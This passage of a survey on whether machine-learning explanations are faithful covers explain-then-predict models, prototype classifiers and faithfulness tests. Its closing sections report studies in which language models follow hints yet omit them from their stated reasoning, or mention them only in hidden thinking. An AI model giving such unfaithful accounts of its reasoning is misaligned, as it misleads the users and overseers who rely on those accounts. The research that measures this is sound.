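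### How far explain-then-predict escapes

Explain-then-predict addresses this objection because its second network receives only the explanation, so the label depends on that text. Replacing the explanation can therefore change the label. Camburu argues that this order makes a faithful explanation more likely, because in predict-then-explain the generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings.

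The guarantee covers only the step from explanation to label. Kumar and Talukdar object that the first network must work out the label before it can write an explanation that supports it. The second network may then need only the form of the explanation to recover the label. In e-SNLI, "Just because X doesn't mean Y" usually signals neutral and "X implies Y" signals entailment, whatever X and Y are. The first network could predict contradiction because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and then write "A man cannot sleep and lean over a truck at the same time." The second network's label would depend on that sentence, but the sentence would not give the first network's reason for predicting contradiction.

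Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the same problem in systems where one network highlights words and another predicts from those words alone. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that judged film reviews as positive or negative, the classifier correctly predicted the system's decision 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the decision that no reader would look for, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the predicting network used it.

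Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to make this kind of dependence testable. It generates one explanation for each of the three possible labels, and a scoring network reads them along with the premise and hypothesis and picks a label. They replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. In one version, accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 88.1 percent, so the content of the explanations hardly mattered. After they retrained the scorer to score an explanation written for the pair higher than a random one of the same form, the same replacement cut accuracy from 91.3 to 35.3 percent, close to chance. The retrained scorer depends on what the explanations say, though the test does not show why it scores one higher than another.

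The design also needs explanations that contain enough information to settle the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a network that read only human-written explanations with one that also read the original input. On e-SNLI, adding the input raised accuracy by only about one point, from 97.67 to 98.72 percent, probably because the annotators had been told to write self-contained explanations. On a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers, it raised accuracy from 68.63 to 80.84 percent. One question from an earlier version of that set asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense as a reply, but a network that never sees the question has to guess what it is answering. Giving it the question supplies the missing information but also lets it ignore the explanation.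 Experiments are needed to tell whether a network does so, and many later measures of faithfulness were tested on e-SNLI.

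## Language from prototypes and synthesized inputs (2016–2026)

Two other approaches start from the target model's own representations instead of human-written reasons. Representation synthesis constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or reproduces a chosen internal vector, to show what that unit or vector encodes. Prototype models compare each new input with prototypes, which are stored or learned examples, and show the closest ones as reasons. Both approaches first produce an example, which can already be a sentence if the model works on text, but which someone still has to describe in words if the model works on pictures.

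### Constructing an input that excites a neuron

To find out what a neuron detects, researchers can run many photographs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. But if a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* to argue for constructing the picture from scratch. If a picture constructed only to activate the lawn mower neuron includes grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass too.

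The search starts from a random picture and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation. Without further constraints, it tends to produce patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural pictures:

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)],

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for picture x, R(x) is larger for less natural pictures, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

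Nguyen and colleagues got most of the naturalness from a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic picture. They searched over codes instead of pixels:

y* = argmax_y [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖].

Here ‖y‖ is the length of the code, and λ = 0.005 worked best. They also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs typically produce.

A similar search can find a y whose picture G(y) reproduces an internal vector v. It minimises ‖E(G(y)) − v‖² + λ‖y‖, where E is the part of the target model up to the chosen layer. G was already trained on a version of this goal, because its pictures had to produce internal features similar to those of the original photographs. They also had to resemble those photographs and fool another network trained to distinguish them from real ones.

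A realistic picture might reflect what the generator tends to draw, not what the neuron detects. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and 1,000 altered classes. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or washed-out pictures for the neurons trained on altered classes. These broad properties must have come at least partly from the neurons. The test is weaker evidence that details, such as the grass around a lawn mower, also come from the neurons.

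### Where a caption can go wrong

This system outputs pictures, so a person or a captioning model would have to supply any sentences. A caption such as "a red lawn mower on a green lawn" mentions the colour, the machine and the grass, but the neuron may respond to only one of them, so a caption that describes the picture accurately could still misdescribe the neuron. One could check the caption by removing the grass from the picture and measuring the activation again.

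One picture may also show only part of what a neuron detects. When Nguyen and colleagues activated the neurons for "American lobster" and "candles" together, they got a picture of people eating a lobster from a plate. A caption based on a picture of a live lobster would leave out lobster served as food. Later systems reduce the problem by asking a language model to summarise many inputs that activate a neuron.

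Clear pictures are the easiest to caption, but they are not necessarily the best evidence of what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron. Unclear pictures were sometimes accurate. The pictures for "school bus" seldom showed a whole bus, and only 2 percent of the training photographs for that class did. When they moved the whole-bus photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the pictures for the new class's neuron showed whole buses.

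### When the synthesized input is a sentence

Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, applied the idea to text and tables as well as pictures. They choose a target output y, such as 100 percent "positive review", and search for a code z that minimises

Σ_i (C(G(z))_i − y_i)²,

where C is the classifier, G is a generator and i runs over the classes. The formula contains no naturalness penalty, so the generator alone has to keep the results realistic.

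The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. It starts with 50 random codes, keeps the ten whose outputs are closest to the target, makes two randomly altered copies of each, and repeats. On a classifier of facial expressions, the search found a picture that the classifier labelled with more than 95 percent confidence in all 1,000 runs. A search using gradients succeeded in 955 of 1,000 runs.

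For a film-review classifier that was right 85 percent of the time, the search produced some sentences typical of reviews, such as "this is a great film and i recommend it to anyone." The classifier confidently mislabelled others, calling "the film is well paced and it is not that good" positive and "the film is not that bad" negative. Barbalau and colleagues concluded that words such as "good" outweighed the negation around them. They had selected the examples they published, but anyone with access to the classifier could test the conclusion by adding "not" to other reviews.

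People inferred the explanation from the reviews that the search generated, and this step can also fail. In the same paper, Barbalau and colleagues synthesized census records that a classifier would label as high or low income. One low-income record described a Mexican-born man with five or six years of schooling who worked 19 hours a week, and the researchers inferred a bias against Mexicans. But the other low-income record they printed described a 19-year-old woman born in the United States. The generator had also learned from census data, so it may combine features that often occur together even if the classifier ignores some of them. Changing only the country of birth in a record would be a better test for this bias.

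### A score made of similarities

Synthesized inputs show what a model responds to in general, while prototype models explain individual predictions by showing examples that were used to calculate them. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that turns an input into a vector, compares that vector with learned prototype vectors, and uses a decoder to display the prototypes as pictures. They described the explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes".

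In general form, the score for class c is

score_c(x) = Σ_j w_cj s_j(x),

where s_j(x) is the similarity between input x and prototype j, and w_cj is the weight of that prototype for class c. The class with the highest score wins. (The network by Li and colleagues uses distances instead of similarities, which reverses the direction of the comparison.)

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the sum with a three-sentence hotel review. For simplicity, it shows only the most important prototype for each sentence.

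| Sentence in the review | Topic of the prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable." | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| "The staff were incredibly helpful." | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "The complimentary breakfast exceeded expectations." | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The positive score is 0.87 + 0.70 + 0.45 = 2.02. The negative score is 0.45, so the model predicts a positive review. A reader can also work out that without the cleanliness prototype, the positive score would fall to 1.15, and the prediction would still be positive if the negative score stayed the same.

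Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, compared parts of pictures instead of whole ones. Their network, ProtoPNet, divides a photograph of a bird into a grid of 49 patches and compares each patch with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. The similarity for a prototype is

s_j(x) = max_z log[(‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε)],

where z is the vector for a patch, p_j is the prototype and ε is a small number. A patch very close to the prototype gets a high score, a distant one gets a score near zero, and only the best patch counts. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing.

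During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype vector with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same species, so the patch the reader sees is the source of the vector the network uses. This replacement could change predictions, but they proved that, under certain conditions, it does not change those whose two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must exceed 13.8, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

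ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 percent accuracy on cropped photographs of birds and 91.4 percent on car models. The output consists of patches, heatmaps and scores, so someone would have to name the part to turn it into "the head looks like a woodpecker's head".

### Prototypes that are already sentences

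A text classifier's prototypes can be shown as sentences. In Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, a network called ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a review to its single closest prototype, which the reader sees as a sentence from the training data. A recurrent network then uses the sequence of matches to predict whether the review is positive. After training with 200 prototypes, Hong and colleagues removed those that the network seldom used. On each of six datasets, between 7 and 23 prototypes were enough to keep the same accuracy. The 15 prototypes for Yelp restaurant reviews fit on half a page and range from "I love this place" to "Food was terrible".

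ProtoryNet uses a recurrent network, rather than a simple weighted sum, to combine the matched prototypes into a prediction. When Hong and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the prototypes' sentiment scores, accuracy on Yelp fell from 96.2 to 82.5 percent. The reader can see which prototypes entered the calculation, but not how the recurrent network combined them.

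*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) introduces Proto-Trex, which adds ten prototypes to a pretrained language model and uses a weighted sum of the input's similarities to them. One version compares whole reviews and another compares groups of words. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) picks out a passage of variable length for each prototype, so it can match "stunning visuals" and "predictable plot" separately in a review that contains both praise and complaints. A logistic regression then combines the similarities.

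| System | What it compares with prototypes | Yelp accuracy | Model without prototypes in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoryNet | Each sentence | 96.2% | 96.7% (DistilBERT) |
| Proto-Trex on GPT-2 | Groups of words | 95.3% | 93.8% (GPT-2) |
| ProtoLens | One passage per prototype | 96.2% | 95.0% (MPNet) |

Prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the loss can be large. With the text encoder from the CLIP model, Proto-Trex reduced accuracy on film reviews from 75.5 to 63.5 percent. ProtoLens's lead over earlier prototype models is also less clear than it seems. On IMDB film reviews, Wei and Zhu report 90.3 percent for ProtoLens and 87.1 percent for ProtoryNet. The ProtoryNet figure matches the result for the version whose sentence encoder Hong and colleagues left untrained. Their version with a trained encoder had reached 91.4 percent.

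All three systems select sentences from their training data instead of composing new ones. ProtoryNet can show that a review resembles "Food was terrible", but it can't write that the food made the review negative even though the service was good.

### What the sum guarantees

Prototype explanations have an advantage over generated justifications because the model's score is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the prototypes, so a list of all the contributions accurately describes the last step of the calculation. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the most important prototype for each film review, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 49.9 percent with GPT-2 and from 80.1 to 69.7 percent with SBERT, a model that represents whole sentences. This confirms that the prototypes affect the decisions, as the design implies, but it doesn't show that the quoted text gives the reason for them.

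A prototype can contribute heavily to a model's prediction and still look implausible as an explanation. For the query "I really like the good food and kind service here", Proto-Trex's most important prototype was a review that praised someone called Oliver and a hidden gem in Mandalay, without mentioning food or service. Its similarity to the query was only 0.52, but this was multiplied by a weight of 8.07, giving a contribution of 4.20. A review that praised both food and service had a similarity of 0.84 but contributed only 2.55.

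The quoted sentence may also differ from the prototype the model uses in its calculation. Replacing prototypes with real training examples did not work well for the word-level version of Proto-Trex, which includes GPT-2. Friedrich and colleagues therefore kept the learned vectors and displayed the nearest training text as an approximation. ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average of three training sentences, so no single sentence matches it exactly.

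Even when the text matches the prototype exactly, the sum does not explain why two items count as similar, because an opaque network computes their vectors. Suppose a bank's prototype classifier refuses an application because it resembles one the bank refused earlier, and both applicants earn little and live in the same postcode. The resemblance did lower the score, but an applicant shown the earlier case would probably blame income, even if the network had placed the two applications close together because of the postcode.

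Some published matches are also hard to interpret. ProtoryNet matched "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" to a complaint that the writer would rather spend that kind of money somewhere with good service. Both sentences are about price, but the first is praise. ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype expressing frustration, with a similarity of 0.676. That phrase could come from a bored viewer or a delighted one, and the score doesn't show which words produced the match.

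Readers can still use prototypes to find errors. In a survey, Hong and colleagues showed 111 people reviews that a model had misclassified. Participants were better at spotting the badly matched prototype with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, an earlier system that compares whole documents. The difference was not significant for people without technical training. Proto-Trex also lets users correct the errors they find. In one case, Friedrich and colleagues replaced a rambling prototype with "They offer a bad service", and accuracy rose from 93.64 to 93.79 percent.

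### Explaining one model with another

Unlike these classifiers, which explain their own predictions, ProtoSurE, the system behind the hotel example, explains a separate language model. Wei and colleagues train a prototype classifier to reproduce the language model's labels and present its prototypes as an explanation of the model. The method needs little data and no correct labels. With 128 hotel reviews, the classifier agreed with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, 96.5 percent of the time.

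On average, the surrogate agreed with the language model 89.6 percent of the time across four language models and four datasets, so its reasons supported a different answer about one time in ten. For a smaller Llama model on encyclopedia entries, agreement was only 70.2 percent. High agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, because two accurate classifiers will agree on easy reviews just by both being right. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a surrogate that matches every decision can rely on different features from the model it imitates.

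Wei and colleagues therefore also tested which sentences mattered to the language models. Across three models, deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as important lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 0.192, compared with 0.138 for the best of four methods that score individual words. Deleting only the top-ranked sentence changed the answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for that method. On GPT-4o-mini, whose internals are not public, ProtoSurE did better than the other methods, but deleting the sentences it ranked as important lowered the probability by only 0.005.

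ProtoSurE is thus somewhat better than competing methods at finding influential sentences. The tests don't show whether the language model treated a sentence as evidence of cleanliness, because the results would be the same if the prototype were about another topic. Wei and colleagues also include a short paragraph explaining that the guest "praises cleanliness and comfort". The method produces only matches and scores, so the paragraph is written in a separate step, which the tests don't cover.

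### Problems across prototype models

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on models that use parts of inputs as prototypes, and concluded that such models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice" because training does not ensure that a prototype means anything to people. Forty-two of the papers dealt with images and only two with text.

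Many models learn several prototypes for the same thing, or prototypes of the background. One medical model learned to recognise harmless skin lesions partly from coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of harmless cases. The prototype exposed this shortcut, which is useful to a developer, but a caption that said "typical harmless lesion" would have hidden it. Another model gave a bird photograph similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for prototypes that people might not find similar to it. Retraining the same model can also produce different prototypes and therefore different explanations. Elhadri and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate prototype explanations, and tests with experts on real tasks were rare because of their cost.

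Every input also has a nearest prototype, however strange the input is. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, address this by learning a range of possible prototypes for each class. They then compare an input's average distance from the prototypes of its predicted class with the same average for training examples of that class. If nearly all the training examples are closer, the explanation is unreliable. The sentence "this looks like that" reads the same whether or not the explanation is reliable, so it would need to come with a warning when it isn't.

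Elhadri and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, could describe what a prototype and an input have in common, for example "this is a bird's head with orange and blue coloring". But they warn that the description would show only what the vision-language model detects, which may not be what the classifier used. They consider changing one property at a time a faithful alternative. If the similarity score stays high after someone recolours the bird's head, the colour was not the reason for the match.

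## Tests of whether written reasons match the decision (2020–2026)

Researchers can also test a written reason by changing one property of the input at a time. If an explanation says a loan was refused because of low income, an inspector can raise the income on the application and run the classifier again. This is hard to do for thousands of free-text explanations, because someone must first work out which input change would test each one. Most tests designed from 2020 onwards avoid that step by measuring what an observer can predict from an explanation or checking whether it contains a particular word.

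### Explanations that give away the answer

Simulatability compares an observer's predictions of a model's output with and without the explanation. A free-text explanation can improve those predictions just by stating the output. For example, "We refused your application because you did not qualify" lets any observer predict a refusal but gives no reason for it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that corrects for this.

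They say that an explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. By their estimate, about 85 percent of human-written explanations for a set of commonsense questions leaked, as did about 97 percent of those in e-SNLI, the dataset of explained sentence pairs. They do not treat leaking as a fault, since a good reason often points to its conclusion. Instead, they calculate the observer's gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results:

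LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]).

Here x is the input, ŷ is the model's output and ê is its explanation. The term 1[ŷ | x, ê] equals 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the n_k explanations in group k, where k is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a bank sends 100 letters, of which 80 leak the decision:

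| Letters | Number | Correct without letter | Correct with letter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80 (100%) | +40 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) | −40 points |
| All letters pooled | 100 | 62 (62%) | 86 (86%) | +24 points |

The whole gain comes from letters that state the decision, while the others mislead the observer. The LAS is therefore (40 − 40)/2 = 0, although the pooled figure suggests that the letters help a lot.

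Hase and colleagues used T5 as the observer and compared four ways of building an explaining network. The best design wrote one explanation for each possible answer and then chose among them, as NILE does. It scored 10.32 on the commonsense questions and 6.74 on e-SNLI, compared with 14.73 and 4.31 for human-written explanations of human answers. The worst design wrote its explanation without conditioning on its own answer, and scored −7.07 and −15.83. Given those explanations, the observer still predicted 94 percent of the network's outputs on e-SNLI, so the problem would not have been visible from raw accuracy.

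To check T5, the automatic observer, three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage agreed with T5's fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53), but agreement on the gains for individual examples was weaker (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to LAS. Leaking the answer was the best predictor of a high rating.

The score has a statistical weakness when nearly all explanations leak, because the few that do not leak determine half of it. A positive score also does not show that the reasons are true, since the bank's false letters about low income also helped an observer.

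### Noise and shared evidence

Another way to test explanations is to look for signs that the label and the explanation come from the same process. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran two such tests on T5 networks that output both together.

In the first, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the label changed while the explanation stayed sound, or the reverse, the two could not be strongly linked. On one set of commonsense questions, both labels and explanations held up under noise with a variance of 15 but had broken down at 20. At the lower noise level, the network answered the hamburger question described earlier with "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At the higher level, it produced fragments of the question and the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger".

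The second test compares which input words matter. The importance of word i is

a_i = Σ_k ‖∂l_k/∂x_i‖₁,

where x_i is the word's vector, l_k is the network's score for output token k, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. Summing over the label's tokens gives each word's importance for the label, and summing over the explanation's tokens gives its importance for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the 10, 20 or 30 percent of words that mattered most for the explanation, retrained the network and measured its labels. Accuracy fell further than it did when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered for the label likewise damaged the explanations.

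The networks passed both tests on three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Passing the noise test may be even weaker evidence than that suggests. Noise strong enough to reduce the output to gibberish damages everything the network computes, so two unrelated processes that read the same damaged input could also fail together.

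### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, edited the input first and then read the explanation. In one example, the premise was about a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The network classified the pair as neutral. When they changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction changed to contradiction, and the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" had changed the prediction, but the explanation did not mention it.

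Let x′ be the input after someone inserts the words W, let f be the network's prediction, and let ê′ be its explanation of the new prediction. The rule is:

if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and W ∩ ê′ = ∅, then ê′ is unfaithful.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a second network to propose insertions that would change the prediction, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested the same four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. The table gives the design with the most failures on each dataset.

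| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Of these, explanation omitted the inserted words | Failures among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense?) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

No design was consistently the best, not even explain-then-predict, which Camburu had expected to be more faithful. In a manual check of 800 cases, no explanation paraphrased an inserted word, so matching the exact word was adequate here.

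The percentages depend on how hard the researchers search for insertions and cover only the reasons that the insertions introduce, so they don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. An inserted word might also act indirectly, by shifting the network's focus to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

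### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Their other test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same prediction. Explanations in e-SNLI use stock phrases, which let a program turn the explanations back into sentence pairs. One network judged a pair neutral and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis. The network labeled this new pair entailment. The original hypothesis had said that the people were chatting before going into a work building, but the explanation did not mention the building.

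For ComVE, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the network still rejected the nonsensical one. Between 22.7 and 40.3 percent of explanations failed, depending on the design. On e-SNLI, only 7.7 to 9.7 percent of all test pairs failed, but the program could rebuild fewer than half of the pairs.

The method needs new rules for every task, and the researchers could find none for the commonsense questions. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, because the rebuilt input is short and oddly worded, and the network may respond to its length or wording.

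### Counting probabilities as well as answers

Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score on the inserted-word test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The test also counts only insertions that change the top answer, so it includes one that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent but excludes one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent.

They replaced the yes-or-no change with the total variation distance between the probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

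TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

With two possible answers, the two shifts just mentioned have distances of 0.02 and 0.48. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating every inserted word doesn't raise a model's score, because the explanations then mention words with little effect as often as influential ones. In one successful case, Siegel and colleagues inserted "joyous" before "horses" in a text about a carriage. The distance was 0.7, and the explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

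The two tests rank explanations differently. These are results for the largest Llama 2 model, which gave its answer before its explanation:

| Task | Inserted word missing after a changed answer | CCT (0 = no relationship) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions with longer explanations) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations were the best of the three when judged by omissions, but their CCT is close to zero because they repeat much of the question, including words that made no difference.

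The correlation still measures only whether a word appears, so an explanation that used "joyous" in an absurd argument would count the same as one that used it sensibly. The test also inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so it provides little evidence about facts such as an income or a postcode.

Researchers can instead have the model propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had ten open models propose changes to an input that would alter their own predictions, then ran the models on the edited inputs to check whether the predictions changed. A model could succeed by rewriting the whole input, so the study also measured how similar each edited input was to the original.

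### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests show at most whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the explanations are faithful. The tests compare only outputs, while faithfulness concerns the process inside the model. A model could compute its answers with one set of weights and its explanations with another, and still have learned to keep the two consistent.

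This objection limits what a pass can prove, but a failure can still rule something out:

| Test | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | The explanations help this observer by more than announcing the answer | The stated reason may be false but correlated with the real one |
| Noise and word importance | The label and the explanation are closely linked | Both may depend on the same words for different reasons |
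| Inserted word | The explanation names the change that altered the prediction | The explanation may have copied the word from the input |
| Rebuilt input | The stated reasons are enough to produce the prediction | The model may have used other reasons the first time |
| CCT | The explanations single out influential words | The explanation may give a word the wrong role |
| The model's own edit | The model knows how it would respond to that edit | It may predict the change without knowing the cause |

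No test in the table can confirm that an explanation is faithful.

The alternative that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, CC-SHAP, requires no edited sentences and no search for particular words. It uses Shapley values, which measure how much each input word contributes to an output by hiding many different combinations of words. The contribution φ_j of word j becomes a share, r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|. Averaging these shares over all the tokens of the answer gives a list C(P), and doing the same for the explanation gives C(E). The score is

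CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(C(P), C(E)),

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions.

Suppose the postcode contributes 0.8 to a bank's decision and income contributes 0.2, but they contribute 0.1 and 0.9 to the letter. CC-SHAP is then about 0.35. A score this low would be a useful warning, but a score of 1 would not mean the letter was true. The generator could also rely mostly on the postcode, infer from it that the applicant is probably poor, and write "your income is too low". Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's workings than the other tests do.

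They also ran existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results differed widely between tests. On e-SNLI, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 passed one test in 1 percent of cases and another in 65 percent. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100 percent on some tests and 0 percent on others, because edits to the input hardly changed its answers. CC-SHAP averaged between −0.11 and 0.18 on e-SNLI for all 11 models, so by this measure the input words that influenced the answers had little in common with those that influenced the explanations. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so running it at scale requires a lot of computing time.

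### Steps written before the answer

Language models often write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer because they become part of the model's input. But unlike the second network in explain-then-predict, the model still has the question as input, so it can answer without using the steps.

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, they added a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). They counted the model's reasoning steps as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the steps did not mention it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) summarises the finding as models interpreting the evidence selectively to reach conclusions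 that seemed settled in advance.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the pattern that influenced it, and so could not report it. This is a fair defence against the charge that the model is hiding its reasons, but the explanation misleads readers just as much.

Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's written reasoning steps instead of the question. They cut the steps short, inserted a mistake, reworded the beginning, or replaced all the steps with dots. If the answer stays the same when dots replace the steps, the model did not need the written steps to reach it. The steps may still describe its reasoning correctly, because the model may have worked out the same thing directly from the question.

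Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the Anthropic paper's main result was that these models failed to acknowledge the influence of hints even in their extended thinking, so longer reasoning had not removed the problem that Turpin and colleagues found.

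Reasoning models usually produce two texts, the thinking and a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined both in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. In another 11.8 percent they appeared in neither, so a user who read only the answer would have seen no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time. The share with a mention only in the thinking ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

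Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. When the hint appealed to a professor's authority, the models acknowledged it in both texts in 58.8 percent of cases. Hints involving unethical information mostly appeared only in the thinking. These figures come from keyword matching, which can count a passing mention as an admission. *Lie to Me* found a similar gap by the same method and treats the numbers as a guide to the gap's direction and rough size.

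### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute what the hint test shows. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation runs through many components at once, so a short explanation has to leave most of it out.

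The study first gave three small language models multiple-choice questions with one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in formatting code, or black squares beside the suggested option. When the models switched to the hinted option, the test labelled at least 80 percent of their explanations unfaithful in every setting, which matched the usual result.

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful explanations. Replacing the steps with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for one model with the black squares. Another test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn the content of one step, then asked for the answer without any steps. For the same model, at least half of the explanations this test could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

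These results show that the steps often influenced the answer. They are consistent with the hint test, because neither experiment tested whether the explanation discloses the professor's opinion. A refusal letter could cite a debt that counted against the applicant and still omit that the applicant's religion also counted.

The main evidence for incompleteness comes from asking the same question many times. If n of the sampled answers switch to the hinted option and c of those mention the hint, then

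faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the formatting code and the black squares, additional samples made little difference. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three hints.

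Faithful@k can be high even when explanations rarely mention the hint. If only 2 of 20 explanations mention it, faithful@10 is 0.76, but faithful@1 is 0.10, so someone who asks the question once has a 90 percent chance of reading an explanation that omits the hint. Under the formula, the score also never falls as k grows, so the rise alone is not enough to tell whether the model always reasons from the hint and occasionally says so, or is only occasionally faithful.

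Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the score cannot rule out chance for an individual question. They argue that chance would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas only the professor's opinion produced a steep rise in the small models. But models may be more likely to cite a person than a formatting code. The paper's abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits, but the experiment collected more explanations without making each one longer.

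Their stronger evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the original steps and c_h the steps written after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

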